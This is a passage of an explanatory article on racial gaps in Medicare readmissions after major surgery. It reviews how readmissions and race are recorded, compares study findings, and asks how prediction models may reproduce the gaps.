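# Racial disparities in Medicare readmissions after major surgery, and whether prediction models carry them forward

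## How Medicare counts readmissions and how hospitals predict them

A hospital readmission is a new inpatient stay that begins within 30 days of a patient's discharge from an earlier one. Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, uses readmission rates as a measure of hospital quality and pays less to hospitals whose rates are too high. Several studies of Medicare patients have found that Black patients are readmitted more often than White patients after major surgery. But *Disparities in Surgical Outcomes in Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare* (2026), a national study of four abdominal operations, found no such gap after adjusting for age, illness and other differences between patients.

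Hospitals and Medicare also use records like these in prediction models, which are statistical or machine-learning programs that estimate each patient's chance of readmission. If the records contain a racial difference, a model trained on them may reproduce, enlarge, hide or reduce it. The effect depends partly on what information Medicare records and what it counts as a readmission.

### Who pays, and what the bill records

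In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer runs the coverage. These private plans often add benefits such as dental care, but they also offer a narrower choice of hospitals and require approval for more services. By 2023, more than half of beneficiaries were in Medicare Advantage. Among the 1.6 million patients in *Disparities in Surgical Outcomes in Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare*, who had surgery between 2016 and 2020, 45.0% of Black patients and 33.6% of White patients had Medicare Advantage. A count that covers only traditional Medicare therefore leaves out a larger share of Black patients than of White patients.

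The penalty program excluded Medicare Advantage patients until fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. ACDIS's *FY 2026 IPPS final rule released*, a notice from an association of hospital documentation specialists, reports that the program's six readmission measures now include those patients and use two years of data instead of three.

Claims data are the billing records that hospitals and doctors send to an insurer, with dates and codes for diagnoses and procedures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains in a guide for hospitals that its claims-based measures use only enrolment records and the claims that hospitals submit to get paid, so hospitals send nothing extra (CMS, 2024). The data are therefore cheap to collect and cover many patients, but they contain little detail about each one. A claim for a bowel operation will show the procedure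 and the patient's diabetes, but usually not whether anyone at home can change a dressing.

Researchers who write about "major surgery" in Medicare tend to pick from a short list of operations:

- coronary bypass, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries
- removal of a lobe of the lung
- repair of an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge) in the aorta, the body's main artery
- colectomy, the removal of all or part of the colon
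- hip replacement

The 2026 national study used a different list of operations: appendectomy, gallbladder removal, hernia repair and colectomy. Only colectomy is on both lists, so a null result in the 2026 study does not directly contradict a gap after heart or lung surgery.

### When a return counts

Mrs Ellis, an invented patient, is 76 and has traditional Medicare. In late February a surgeon removes part of her colon after repeated infections, and she goes home on March 3. This stay is the index admission. The 30-day readmission window starts at discharge, not the operation, so it closes on April 2. On March 14 she has a fever and goes to a different hospital, nearer her home, which admits her with an abscess where the surgeon had operated.

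That return counts as a readmission under MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Measure #479*, a vendor's copy of the CMS rules for rating groups of doctors. The return must be unplanned, and an acute-care hospital must admit the patient within the 30 days. The cause doesn't matter, so a broken wrist would have counted as much as the abscess. The second hospital can be different from the first, but admissions to federal hospitals, such as those for military veterans, don't count.

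If Mrs Ellis comes back on April 5, day 33, her return falls outside the 30-day window and does not count. If she comes back to the same hospital on the day she left, with the same condition, CMS treats the two stays as one. If she comes back there that day with a different condition, it is a readmission. Two returns within the window count as one readmission. A night in the emergency department without an admission does not count, because it is not an inpatient stay.

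Planned returns do not count either. CMS identifies them by applying three rules to the billing codes. Transplant surgery, maintenance chemotherapy and rehabilitation are always planned. Any other return is planned only if the patient comes in for a scheduled procedure and is not acutely ill. A stay for an acute illness or a complication of earlier care is never planned, so a return for the abscess is unplanned. CMS also ignores whatever follows a planned readmission. If Mrs Ellis has a planned stay in the middle of March and an emergency a week later, the emergency does not count against her colon operation. It may still count against the planned stay, since a readmission can also serve as an index admission, according to a draft of CMS's methods.

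Billing codes appear to separate planned from unplanned readmissions fairly well. For *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, reviewers read the charts of 300 pairs of stays, including 75 surgical pairs and another 75 for hip or knee replacement. Of the readmissions that a version of the CMS rules had flagged as unplanned, 94.1% were in fact unplanned. Unplanned readmissions misclassified as planned have less effect on the count because the planned group is small. *An Opportunity to Improve Medicare's Planned Readmissions Measure* (2017) found that the CMS rules classed only 1,252 of 16,116 readmissions to 131 hospitals, about 8%, as planned. The paper suggests that some of those were also emergencies.

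CMS does not count patients who left hospital against medical advice, were transferred to another acute-care hospital, or lacked a full year of traditional Medicare before the operation. If Mrs Ellis had switched from Medicare Advantage the previous autumn, this measure would include neither her operation nor her abscess.

Other definitions of a readmission differ enough to matter when two published rates disagree. The 2026 national study used a broad definition common in research, counting any inpatient stay within 30 days, planned or unplanned, at any facility that billed Medicare. Maryland's hospital regulator, HSCRC, counts only unplanned readmissions, whether to the same hospital or another in the state, and is considering whether to include emergency and observation visits. Premier's *Readmission Methodology* describes a hospital analytics tool that counts only returns to the same facility,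 so Mrs Ellis's return would not count as a readmission for the hospital that operated on her.

### Where the race field comes from

Medicare has always gotten most members' race from the Social Security Administration rather than asking them. For decades, the agency included a voluntary question about race on the application for a Social Security card. If Mrs Ellis applied at 16, in 1966, she could choose White, Black or Other. The agency added Hispanic, Asian/Pacific Islander and American Indian/Alaska Native in 1980. It stopped routinely collecting race in 1989 because parents had begun getting their children's Social Security numbers when they registered the birth. Most current beneficiaries gave their answer before then, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *A Resource Guide for Using Medicare's Enrollment Race and Ethnicity Data* (2023).

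Researchers can choose between two versions of the race field. The original mostly records the race people reported to Social Security. CMS creates the newer version by running an algorithm over the original, which reclassifies some people as Hispanic or Asian/Pacific Islander based on their surname, where they live, and whether they asked for letters in Spanish. The effect on those groups is large, with the Hispanic share of beneficiaries rising from 3% to 8.7%. The algorithm was not designed to change how Black patients are classified.

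To test the newer version, the inspector general's staff compared it with the race and ethnicity that about 5 million nursing-home residents, or caregivers on their behalf, had reported. *Inaccuracies in Medicare's Race and Ethnicity Data* (HHS Office of Inspector General, June 2022) gives the results for the three groups with the most errors, and *Medicare Beneficiaries' Race and Ethnicity Data Inaccurate* (HealthITAnalytics) gives the results for Black and White residents.

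| Group | Medicare lists them here, but they do not identify this way | They identify this way, but Medicare does not list them here |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1% | 4% |
| Black | 4% | 3% |
| Hispanic | 28% | 13% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 17% | 24% |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 46% | 35% |

The data describe nursing-home residents, not surgical patients, but they show clearly enough that comparisons of Black and White patients are fairly reliable, while comparisons involving the other groups are not. Suppose 15% of Black patients and 12% of White patients are actually readmitted and, in the worst case, everyone wrongly listed in one of these groups belongs to the other. With the errors in the first two rows, the records would show 14.9% and 12.0%. Errors of this size, if unrelated to who is readmitted, would slightly narrow a gap but could not create one.

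The original field is less reliable for Hispanic patients because it records many of them as White, Black or Other. *Disparities in Surgical Outcomes in Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare* used this field, and only 2.3% of its patients were recorded as Hispanic. Both versions allow only one category per person, so someone who is Black and Hispanic is recorded as one or the other.

The race field records a social category. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Receipt of Nonpharmacologic Care*, a study of back pain that used the newer version of the field, treats race as "a social rather than a biologic or genetic construct", and *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation* notes that how people identify changes with place, time and context. The recorded category does not itself cause surgical complications. If patients in one group are readmitted more often, the reasons lie in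 factors associated with the category: their health before surgery, their income, the hospital that treated them and the care they received afterwards.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

Studies report the readmission gap in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the difference in percentage points. In the same invented example, 15 of 100 Black patients and 12 of 100 White patients return, so the gap is 3 percentage points.

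An odds ratio compares the odds of readmission in two groups, where the odds are the number of patients who return divided by the number who do not. The odds are 15/85, or 0.176, for the Black patients and 12/88, or 0.136, for the White patients, which gives an odds ratio of 1.29. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

A readmission rate of 15% is 25% higher than a rate of 12%, but the odds ratio is 1.29. Reading that ratio as "29% more likely to return" overstates the difference, as it always does with odds ratios, slightly when readmission is rare and badly when it is common. Converting an odds ratio to percentage points also requires knowing how common readmission is. If only 2% of White patients were readmitted, the same ratio would mean a gap of about 0.6 percentage points instead of 3.

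Most published figures are also adjusted, meaning that researchers used statistics to compare patients who are alike in age, illness and other factors they chose. The 2026 national study adjusted for dual eligibility, which means having both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Its finding of no gap therefore applies to Black and White patients who are similarly poor as well as similarly ill. If poverty is one reason Black patients are readmitted, the adjustment removes its effect from the comparison.

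### Two uses for a prediction

Before sending a patient home, a hospital can use a prediction model to estimate how likely she is to be readmitted. The model can use her age, diagnoses and earlier stays to calculate this likelihood, called a risk score. Staff then choose a threshold and treat patients who score above it as high-risk, offering them, for example, a phone call on the second day after discharge or a visit from a nurse.

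A readmission model learns to estimate risk from thousands of past hospital stays, each labeled by whether the record shows a readmission. Those labels depend on the rules for counting readmissions. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* describes a model for patients who have had surgery for cancer of the womb lining. It counts the first unplanned return on days 1 to 30, which excludes a return on the day of discharge, though CMS rules can count one as a readmission. If a hospital trains a model only on its own records, patients readmitted elsewhere will be labeled as not readmitted, and the model will learn to underestimate the risk for similar patients.

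Medicare also uses models to estimate how many readmissions a hospital or group of doctors should have had, given how ill its patients were. In the version that MDinteractive reprints, CMS sorts stays into five categories, one of which is surgery and gynaecology, and fits a separate model to each. Suppose a group of doctors has 200 surgical patients, whose individual risks under the model add up to 24 expected readmissions. If 30 patients return, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions is 30/24, or 1.25. If the national rate is 15%, the group's standardised rate is 1.25 × 15%, or 18.75%. CMS also smooths the ratios, so that a practice with few patients does not get an extreme result by chance, and combines the five into one figure.

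The program that penalises hospitals uses a related ratio, that of predicted to expected readmissions, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Excess Readmission Ratio Specifications*. The program covers six conditions and procedures, which are listed in CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. The only operations among them are bypass surgery and planned hip or knee replacement, so readmissions after colectomies or lung surgery do not affect the penalty.

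Comparing hospitals and predicting a patient's readmission call for different models, even when the data are the same. If Mrs Ellis's wound had begun to leak before she went home, a hospital would want its scoring model to include the leak, since it makes a return more likely. CMS deliberately leaves out diagnoses that may be complications of the index stay, because otherwise a surgical error could raise the hospital's expected readmission rate.

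Errors in predicted risk also affect different people depending on how the prediction is used. If a model underestimates Black patients' risk, nurses who work from its scores will not call some Black patients who are going to return, and in Medicare's calculation a hospital with many Black patients will look worse than it is. If the model overestimates their risk, the nurses will spend some time on unnecessary calls, and in Medicare's calculation poor care at that hospital can look like the ordinary result of treating sicker people.

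## How large the gap after major surgery is

Between 2007 and 2010, 14.8% of Black Medicare patients and 12.8% of White ones returned to hospital within 30 days of major surgery, a gap of 2 percentage points. Tsai, Orav and Joynt calculated these rates in *Disparities in surgical 30-day readmission rates for medicare beneficiaries by race* (2014), using national records of the five operations that usually represent major surgery. They counted aneurysm repair through a large incision separately from repair from inside the artery, making six operations in total.

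Black patients had 1.19 times the odds of readmission that White patients had, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.16 to 1.22. The interval is narrow because the sample was so large. The two rates alone imply a ratio of 1.18, so either adjusting for illness changed little or the rates were already adjusted. The gap also remained when the researchers accounted for where patients had surgery. Outside minority-serving hospitals, which are those with the highest shares of Black patients, Black patients had 1.20 times the odds of White patients.

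In the same year, Girotti and colleagues published a study of Medicare patients who had major surgery between 2006 and 2008. *Social determinants of health and their impact on postcolectomy surgery readmissions*, a later paper on bowel surgery, gives their sample as 254,382 patients, compared with 1.5 million for Tsai and colleagues. According to *Medicare Advantage Associated With More Racial Disparity Than Traditional Medicare* (Li, Cen and colleagues, 2017), both studies found that Black patients in traditional Medicare were readmitted more often even after adjustment for important patient and hospital risk factors. The two studies are not fully independent, because their years overlap and many of the same patients probably appear in both.

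### New York in 2013

Li and colleagues examined whether the gap differed in private plans. They used New York State hospital records for the same six operations to compare 13,703 patients in traditional Medicare with 6,632 in Medicare Advantage, all aged 65 or over. They counted readmissions for any cause to any acute-care hospital in the state, but excluded patients whose discharge record showed a planned return. They also excluded operations in December because they had no 2014 records in which to look for readmissions.

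Before adjustment, 15.5% of Black patients and 11.2% of White patients in traditional Medicare were readmitted, an odds ratio of 1.45. In Medicare Advantage, the rates were 17.2% and 9.8%, an odds ratio of 1.91. The odds ratios fell to 1.33 in traditional Medicare and 1.64 in Medicare Advantage after the researchers adjusted for factors including age, chronic conditions, the type of operation, whether it was an emergency, the typical income in the patient's ZIP code and several features of the hospital.

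Based on those results, the paper describes Black patients as 33% and 64% "more likely" to return, which overstates the gap because these percentages compare odds rather than probabilities. If 11.2% of White patients return, an odds ratio of 1.33 means that about 14.4% of Black patients do, a rate 28% higher.

The adjusted results give only weak support to the paper's title. The odds ratio in Medicare Advantage was 1.23 times the one in traditional Medicare, but the confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 1.70, so the data are compatible with no difference between the programs. The difference was not statistically significant even before adjustment. The sample included only 741 Black patients in traditional Medicare and 676 in Medicare Advantage, and the published rates imply that about 115 in each group were readmitted. Li and colleagues say in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract,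 that the adjusted difference was not significant. *Disparities in Surgical Outcomes in Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare* later cited the study as finding "almost double the racial disparity" in private plans. The evidence of a gap within each program is stronger, although the interval for traditional Medicare starts at 1.04, just above the value of 1 that would mean no gap.

The crude rates also look inconsistent. White patients made up 95% of the traditional Medicare group, so the overall rate should be close to the White rate, at about 11.4%, but the paper gives 13.2%. The same calculation for Medicare Advantage gives 10.6%, but the paper gives 13.1%. The Black and White rates do match the odds ratios, so they may be estimates from the statistical model, which accounted for the grouping of patients within hospitals, rather than plain percentages. If the overall rates and the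 Black rates are both right, the White rates must be about 13.1% in traditional Medicare and 12.6% in Medicare Advantage. The crude gaps would then be 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points instead of 4.3 and 7.4, and the traditional Medicare gap would be close to the national figure from a few years earlier.

### Hip and knee replacement

Joint replacements are the most common inpatient operations in Medicare, and there are enough of them to track the gap from year to year. *Racial Differences in Care and Outcomes after Total Hip and Knee Arthroplasties* (2022) used Medicare claims for 1,483,221 hip and knee replacements between 2013 and 2018, about 5% of them on Black patients. It counted readmissions within 90 days, so its results are not directly comparable with the 30-day results. The odds ratio fell from 1.38 (confidence interval 1.32 to 1.44) in 2013 to 1.21 (1.13 to 1.29) in 2018. The intervals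 do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

Black patients also probably had not become healthier relative to White patients. Their odds of having at least one condition on a standard list of chronic illnesses were 1.32 times those of White patients in both 2013 and 2018.

*Association of Medicare Mandatory Bundled Payment System for Hip and Knee* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2020) gives actual readmission rates from a study of about 750,000 joint replacements in 170 metropolitan areas. In 67 of those areas, Medicare began a payment scheme in April 2016 that made hospitals responsible for the cost of care in the 90 days after discharge. The rates below are unadjusted and exclude readmissions for conditions that Medicare considered irrelevant to the joint replacement. The odds ratios are calculated from these rates.

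| Areas and period | Black patients | White patients | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scheme, January 2013 to June 2015 | 20.4% | 16.0% | 4.4 | 1.35 |
| Without the scheme, April 2016 to September 2017 | 16.7% | 13.1% | 3.6 | 1.33 |
| With the scheme, January 2013 to June 2015 | 21.8% | 16.5% | 5.3 | 1.41 |
| With the scheme, April 2016 to September 2017 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 3.4 | 1.33 |

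In the areas without the scheme, the gap shrank by 0.8 percentage points while the odds ratio hardly changed. Readmissions fell by 18% in both groups, which meant a larger drop in percentage points for Black patients because their rate was higher to begin with. This counts as progress if the aim is fewer extra readmissions, even though the relative risk stayed almost the same.

The drop from 1.38 to 1.21 in the larger study is harder to dismiss in this way because the odds ratio itself fell. Differences in the data could explain why the two studies disagree. Kim and colleagues' data end in September 2017, cover only some metropolitan areas and exclude some causes of readmission.

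An older study of joint replacement in Connecticut, which included patients with every kind of insurance, also found a gap. *Racial Disparities in Periprosthetic Joint Infections after Primary Total Joint Arthroplasty* (Pinkney, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that Black patients in that study were 68% more likely than White patients to return to the hospital within 30 days from 2005 to 2015 overall, but that the difference narrowed after 2009.

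Fewer readmissions could also mean that some patients are getting less care than they need. Jashvant Poeran, a co-author of the study of 1.48 million operations, raised this possibility in Mount Sinai's press release about the findings, *Comprehensive Care Program Helped Reduce Some Racial Disparities* (2022). He pointed out that Medicare had also paid less for Black patients' outpatient care, which might mean some of them were not getting enough care after discharge.

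### Four abdominal operations

*Disparities in Surgical Outcomes in Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare*, a national study of more recent operations, found essentially no gap, whereas the evidence above suggests one of perhaps 1 or 2 percentage points. About 133,000 of the study's 1.6 million patients were Black.

| Adjusted 30-day readmission | Black patients | White patients | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) |
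|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 15.5% | 15.4% | 0.06 (−0.26 to 0.39) |
| Medicare Advantage | 12.9% | 13.0% | −0.10 (−0.43 to 0.22) |

The intervals rule out an adjusted gap of even half a percentage point in either program, well below the 2 points that Tsai and colleagues reported for their six operations. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not due to too small a sample.

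The rates in the table are model estimates rather than observed rates. The researchers first weighted the patients so that those in the two programs were similar in age, illness and other respects. They then used regression to estimate how often each group would be readmitted if the groups were alike in sex, age, chronic conditions, type and year of operation, dual eligibility, whether the admission was unplanned, and the region where they had surgery. The main text includes only these adjusted rates, and the crude rates are in an appendix. The adjusted 15.5% is therefore not comparable with the crude 15.5% from New York, and the match doesn't show that Black patients' readmission rate stayed the same.

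Both racial groups were readmitted about 2.5 percentage points less often in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, a far larger difference than the one between the groups. Private plans may be better at preventing readmissions, but healthier people may also be more likely to join them, and adjustment can only correct for illness recorded in the claims.

The same study did find a racial gap in complications. In traditional Medicare, 31.4% of Black patients and 29.6% of White patients had a complication within 30 days, after adjustment. The gap was slightly larger in Medicare Advantage, at 2.2 percentage points. Deaths don't explain why more complications didn't lead to more readmissions. A higher death rate among Black patients could have hidden a readmission gap, because patients who die cannot be readmitted, but their adjusted 30-day death rate was about the same as White patients'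 in traditional Medicare and slightly lower in Medicare Advantage.

Timing is a more plausible explanation. Li and colleagues cite research by Merkow and colleagues, who found that new complications after discharge predict readmission, rather than the worsening of complications that began in hospital. If most of the extra complications among Black patients appeared before they went home, they would have lengthened the first stay without causing a second. The gap in serious complications fits this explanation. These were complications combined with an unusually long stay, and they were about 2 points more common among Black patients in both programs. But the numbers would look much the same if some Black patients had developed complications at home and not gone back to hospital when they should have.

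### Before and after adjustment

Adjustment can shrink or widen the gap, as shown by studies that report enough to compare it before and after, so adjustment did not necessarily hide a real gap in the abdominal study. One of these studies, *Racial Disparities in 30-day Readmission After Orthopaedic Surgery* (Bergstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), is not a Medicare study and is included only for comparison. It used a registry of adults of all ages at more than 700 hospitals. The crude odds ratios in the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

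| Patients | Crude rates, Black and White | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six operations, traditional Medicare, New York (Li and colleagues) | 15.5% and 11.2% | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Six operations, Medicare Advantage, New York (Li and colleagues) | 17.2% and 9.8% | 1.91 | 1.64 |
| Colectomy, all adults and insurers, four states (*Social determinants of health and their impact on postcolectomy surgery readmissions*) | 12.5% and 10.8% | 1.18 | 1.07 |
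| Orthopaedic surgery, all adults, registry (Bergstein and colleagues) | 4.3% and 4.0% | 1.08 | 1.18 |

In New York, adjustment removed a little over a quarter of the excess odds. Black patients there were more likely to have had an emergency operation (in traditional Medicare, 40.5% versus 30.5%) and to have diabetes or kidney failure. They were also more likely to have had a colectomy and less likely to have had a hip replacement. In the colectomy data, adjustment removed more than half of the excess.

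In the orthopaedic registry, adjustment made the gap bigger. Black patients there were 57 years old on average and White patients almost 64, and younger people are less likely to be readmitted, so the crude comparison understated the gap between patients of the same age. The registry's adjusted ratio of 1.18 is almost identical to the national Medicare figure of 1.19, but the crude gap was only 0.3 percentage points because few orthopaedic patients are readmitted within 30 days.

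Prediction models are trained on unadjusted records, so their training data contain the crude gap. The adjusted gap roughly measures how much of that difference is not explained by age, diagnoses and similar information. If it is close to zero, a model that has this information but not the patient's race can in principle predict about the right number of readmissions in both groups. If it is large, the same model will tend to underestimate the risk for Black patients.

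### Why the abdominal result differs

The studies measured poverty differently. Li and colleagues used the typical income in a patient's ZIP code, which is a crude measure in a city where rich and poor people share one. The abdominal study used dual eligibility, which describes the individual patient, so adjusting for it may have removed more of the gap. Tsai and colleagues also concluded that poverty accounted for part of the difference they found.

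Dual eligibility for Medicare and Medicaid probably explains only part of a 2-percentage-point gap in readmissions. In Kim and colleagues' data on joint replacement before the payment scheme, 16.6% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had Medicaid. For that 13-point difference alone to produce a 2-point gap, the readmission rate would have to be about 15 points higher for patients with Medicaid than for everyone else. In the four-state colectomy data, the unadjusted rate was only 7 points higher for patients with Medicaid than for those with private insurance, which would produce a gap of about 0.9 points. This is a rough calculation, and the racial difference in Medicaid coverage may well be larger among patients who need urgent abdominal surgery.

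The abdominal study also compared patients within the same hospital region. If Black patients are more likely to live in regions where readmission is common among all patients, a simple national comparison would show a racial gap that this method would not. That might help explain the contrast with the national data from 2007 to 2010. It is less useful for explaining the New York results, because Li and colleagues found that the gap there was largely between Black and White patients who had surgery at the same hospital.

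Emergencies were more common in the abdominal study, where about 59% of operations in traditional Medicare were unplanned, while 37% of those in New York were urgent or emergency cases. A planned hip replacement gives a hospital weeks to control the patient's diabetes and arrange help at home, and patients with a regular doctor and money to spare may benefit most from that time. Emergency patients don't have that time, so a study made up mostly of emergencies might find a smaller gap. Testing this hypothesis would require separate estimates for planned and unplanned operations. Adjusting for emergency admission can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues also adjusted for it and still found a gap.

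Evidence from other operations suggests that the gap had not disappeared by 2016. Black patients still had higher odds of readmission after joint replacement in 2018, the middle of the abdominal study's period. Outside Medicare, Bergstein and colleagues' orthopaedic data run from 2015 to 2019. A newer registry study of operations for an enlarged prostate, *Racial and ethnic disparities in selection of benign prostate hyperplasia surgery* (2026), found unplanned readmission rates of 4.5% for Black patients and 3.7% for White patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.20. The gap after joint replacement did narrow, so the abdominal study's later dates may explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

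The difference in operations seems the most likely reason. More than half of the patients in the New York study had a hip replacement, and only about a fifth had a colectomy, the only operation the two studies shared. The four-state study covered only colectomies from 2009 to 2014, and its adjusted odds ratio of 1.07 amounts to a gap of about 0.7 percentage points. Fewer than half of its patients had Medicare, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the adjusted gap after bowel surgery was already small before the abdominal study began.

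The gap also varied by operation within the orthopaedic registry. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.41 after hand and wrist surgery and 1.08 after foot and ankle surgery, though the second result was also compatible with no gap. A single figure for "major surgery" therefore depends heavily on which operations it includes. The abdominal study combined its four operations into one estimate. Separate results for colectomy, from the same records and with the same adjustments, would show how much of the disagreement with the earlier studies comes from the choice of operations.

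## Illness, poverty and the hospital as causes of the gap

Black patients can have a higher readmission rate than White patients because they are readmitted more often than White patients at the same hospitals, or because a larger share of them have surgery at hospitals where patients of every race are readmitted more often. Researchers therefore divide the gap into a within-hospital part and a between-hospital part. This helps narrow down the possible causes, such as illness, poverty and nurse staffing, but it doesn't show which of them are responsible.

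### Splitting a gap in two

Suppose an invented city has two hospitals, North and South, where 400 Black and 400 White patients have surgery in a year.

| Patients who return within 30 days | Black patients | White patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48 of 300 (16%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 2 |
| South | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 2 |
| Both hospitals | 60 of 400 (15%) | 44 of 400 (11%) | 4 |

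The citywide gap is 4 percentage points, but the gap at each hospital is 2. If Black patients used the two hospitals in the same proportions as White patients, a quarter at North and three-quarters at South, but kept their own readmission rate at each, 13% would be readmitted instead of 15%. This 2-point drop is the between-hospital part of the gap. The remaining 2 points, from 13% down to the White rate of 11%, are the within-hospital part.

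The within-hospital part doesn't depend on which group's choice of hospital is used as the standard, but only because the gap is the same at both hospitals. If the gap were 1 point at North and 3 at South, the within-hospital part would be 2.5 points using White patients' choice of hospital and 1.5 using Black patients' choice.

North's high readmission rate may come from poor care, or from patients who are sicker in ways that claims don't record. A racial gap within North also doesn't prove that its staff treat Black patients worse, because patients discharged from the same ward can have very different amounts of help at home.

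With real data, researchers usually estimate the within-hospital part by regression. CMS does this for poverty, according to *Factors Associated With Disparities in Hospital Readmission Rates Among US Adults*. For each hospital, CMS calculates the difference in predicted risk between a patient with dual eligibility and one without, assuming both have the same average mix of illnesses.

Some gaps come entirely from differences in which hospitals patients use. Medical Xpress' *Racial disparities in readmissions higher at 'minority-serving' hospitals* (2010) reports on Medicare patients with heart failure, not surgical patients. Overall, 24.1% of Black patients and 23.3% of White patients were readmitted. Minority-serving hospitals treated 40% of the Black patients but only 5% of the White patients, and their readmission rates were 26.2% for Black patients and 25.1% for White patients. These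 figures imply rates of about 22.7% for Black patients and 23.2% for White patients at all other hospitals. If Black patients had used the two types of hospital in the same proportions as White patients, their overall rate would have been about 22.9%, below the White rate.

### Race and site of care

The surgical data look different. Tsai and colleagues' national study, which found a 2-point gap after six major operations, also compared four groups of patients by race and type of hospital. *Thirty-day readmission rates for medicare beneficiaries by race and site of care* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2011) had made the same comparison for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. It defined minority-serving hospitals as the tenth of hospitals with the highest proportion of Black patients. The table shows its heart attack results beside the surgical ones. All the patients had traditional Medicare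 or came from the national Medicare records, and the odds ratios are adjusted.

| Patients and hospital | Major surgery, odds ratio | Heart attack, odds ratio | Heart attack, readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, other hospitals | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) | 20.9% |
| White, minority-serving | 1.15 | 1.23 | 24.6% |
| Black, other hospitals | 1.20 | 1.20 | 23.3% |
| Black, minority-serving | 1.34 | 1.35 | 26.4% |

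At minority-serving hospitals, Black surgical patients had 1.17 times the odds of readmission of White patients (1.34/1.15, both measured against White patients at other hospitals). At other hospitals, they had 1.20 times the odds. The racial gap was nearly the same in both places, so moving patients between the two types of hospital would not have removed it.

The part of the gap that lies between hospitals can be roughly estimated. White surgical patients returned about 1.6 percentage points more often at minority-serving hospitals (odds ratio 1.15). If the share of patients using those hospitals was 35 points higher among Black patients, as in the heart-failure data, the choice of hospital would account for about 0.6 of the 2-point gap. This estimate compares only two broad types of hospital, and hospitals of the same type can differ a lot. But it is consistent with Li and colleagues'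 finding that most of the surgical gap in New York was between patients at the same hospital.

After a heart attack, the effects of race and site overlapped more. Multiplying their separate odds ratios gives 1.48, well above the actual combined figure of 1.35, and the odds ratio between Black and White patients at minority-serving hospitals was only about 1.10. Site was also the stronger factor across the three medical conditions combined, with an odds ratio of 1.23 against 1.13 for race. After surgery, race was the stronger factor, at 1.19 against 1.14 for site. Joynt's team concluded that the medical gap was "at least in part, a systems problem", according to MDedge. Perhaps site matters less in surgery because fewer hospitals do bypass or lung operations, and those that do are more alike.

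*Association of Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities With Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized* (Downing, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a later study of the same three medical conditions in traditional Medicare, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reported average within-hospital gaps of 4.3 points for heart attack, 2.8 for heart failure and 3.7 for pneumonia, and little difference between hospitals. To calculate the within-hospital gaps, the researchers compared each hospital's results for Black patients with other hospitals' results for Black patients, did the same for White patients, and multiplied each ratio by that racial group's overall readmission rate. The ratios for the two groups were almost identical on average, so the reported gaps mostly restate the overall difference between the groups. In the invented city, this method would give a within-hospital gap of about 4 points,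 although the gap at each hospital is 2.

The stronger evidence in that study is that White patients' readmission rates had little relation to the share of Black patients at their hospital. To compare the groups reliably, Downing and colleagues excluded hospitals with fewer than 25 Black or 25 White patients, which removed about 74% of hospitals for heart failure and 90% for heart attack. Because this excluded hospitals with almost no Black patients, the comparison can miss some of the effects of segregation.

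A study of more than 168,000 patients who had colon or rectal surgery in California provides some direct evidence on why minority-serving hospitals have higher readmission rates after surgery (summarised in American Hospital Association, 2016). At the 47 hospitals the researchers classed as minority-serving, 63% of patients belonged to a minority, compared with 17% elsewhere. Patient factors such as race, income and insurance explained up to 65% of those hospitals' higher odds of readmission, and hospital factors such as the number of operations explained up to 40%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. If poorer patients tend to have surgery at hospitals that do fewer operations, the same extra readmissions can count towards both patient and hospital factors.

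### Matching one difference at a time

A regression that adjusts for many factors at once can make a gap disappear without showing which factor was responsible. In *Nurse staffing and postsurgical outcomes in black adults*, for example, Black patients had 1.42 times the odds of dying within 30 days of surgery after adjustment for age and sex. The difference was no longer significant in a model that added income and other social measures, illness, type of operation and hospital characteristics, but any of those could explain the change.

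Tapered matching adds the factors in stages. Lasater, Rosenbaum and colleagues, in *Explaining racial disparities in surgical survival*, used it on patients in traditional Medicare who had general surgery, mostly on the abdomen, at 571 hospitals in California, Florida, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They kept the same Black patients throughout and chose a new set of White patients at each stage:

1. **Demographics.** They matched each Black patient to a White patient of similar age and the same sex, in the same state and year.
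2. **Procedure.** They chose again, this time also requiring exactly the same operation, from a list of 136 codes.
3. **Illness at admission.** They chose a third time, adding 34 chronic conditions, the estimated risk of death, whether the case was an emergency, any transfer from another hospital and the expected length of the operation.

Because the Black patients are the same at every stage, any change in the gap comes from the White comparison group. In the later period, the researchers picked 4,964 White patients at each stage from a pool of about 74,000. Before they matched on illness, 51% of the Black patients and 33% of the White patients had diabetes, even though the Black patients were on average 1.5 years younger than White patients as a whole.

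The paper's main outcome is death, but an appendix also reports a combined outcome of readmission or death within 30 days. The journal posted the appendix with the paper's peer-review drafts, which were titled *Racial Disparities in Surgical Survival*. Among Black patients, 24.5% had the combined outcome in 2004–2006 and 21.7% in 2013–2015.

| White patients matched on | Rate, 2004–2006 | Gap (points) | Rate, 2013–2015 | Gap (points) |
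|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 19.1% | 5.4 | 18.4% | 3.3 |
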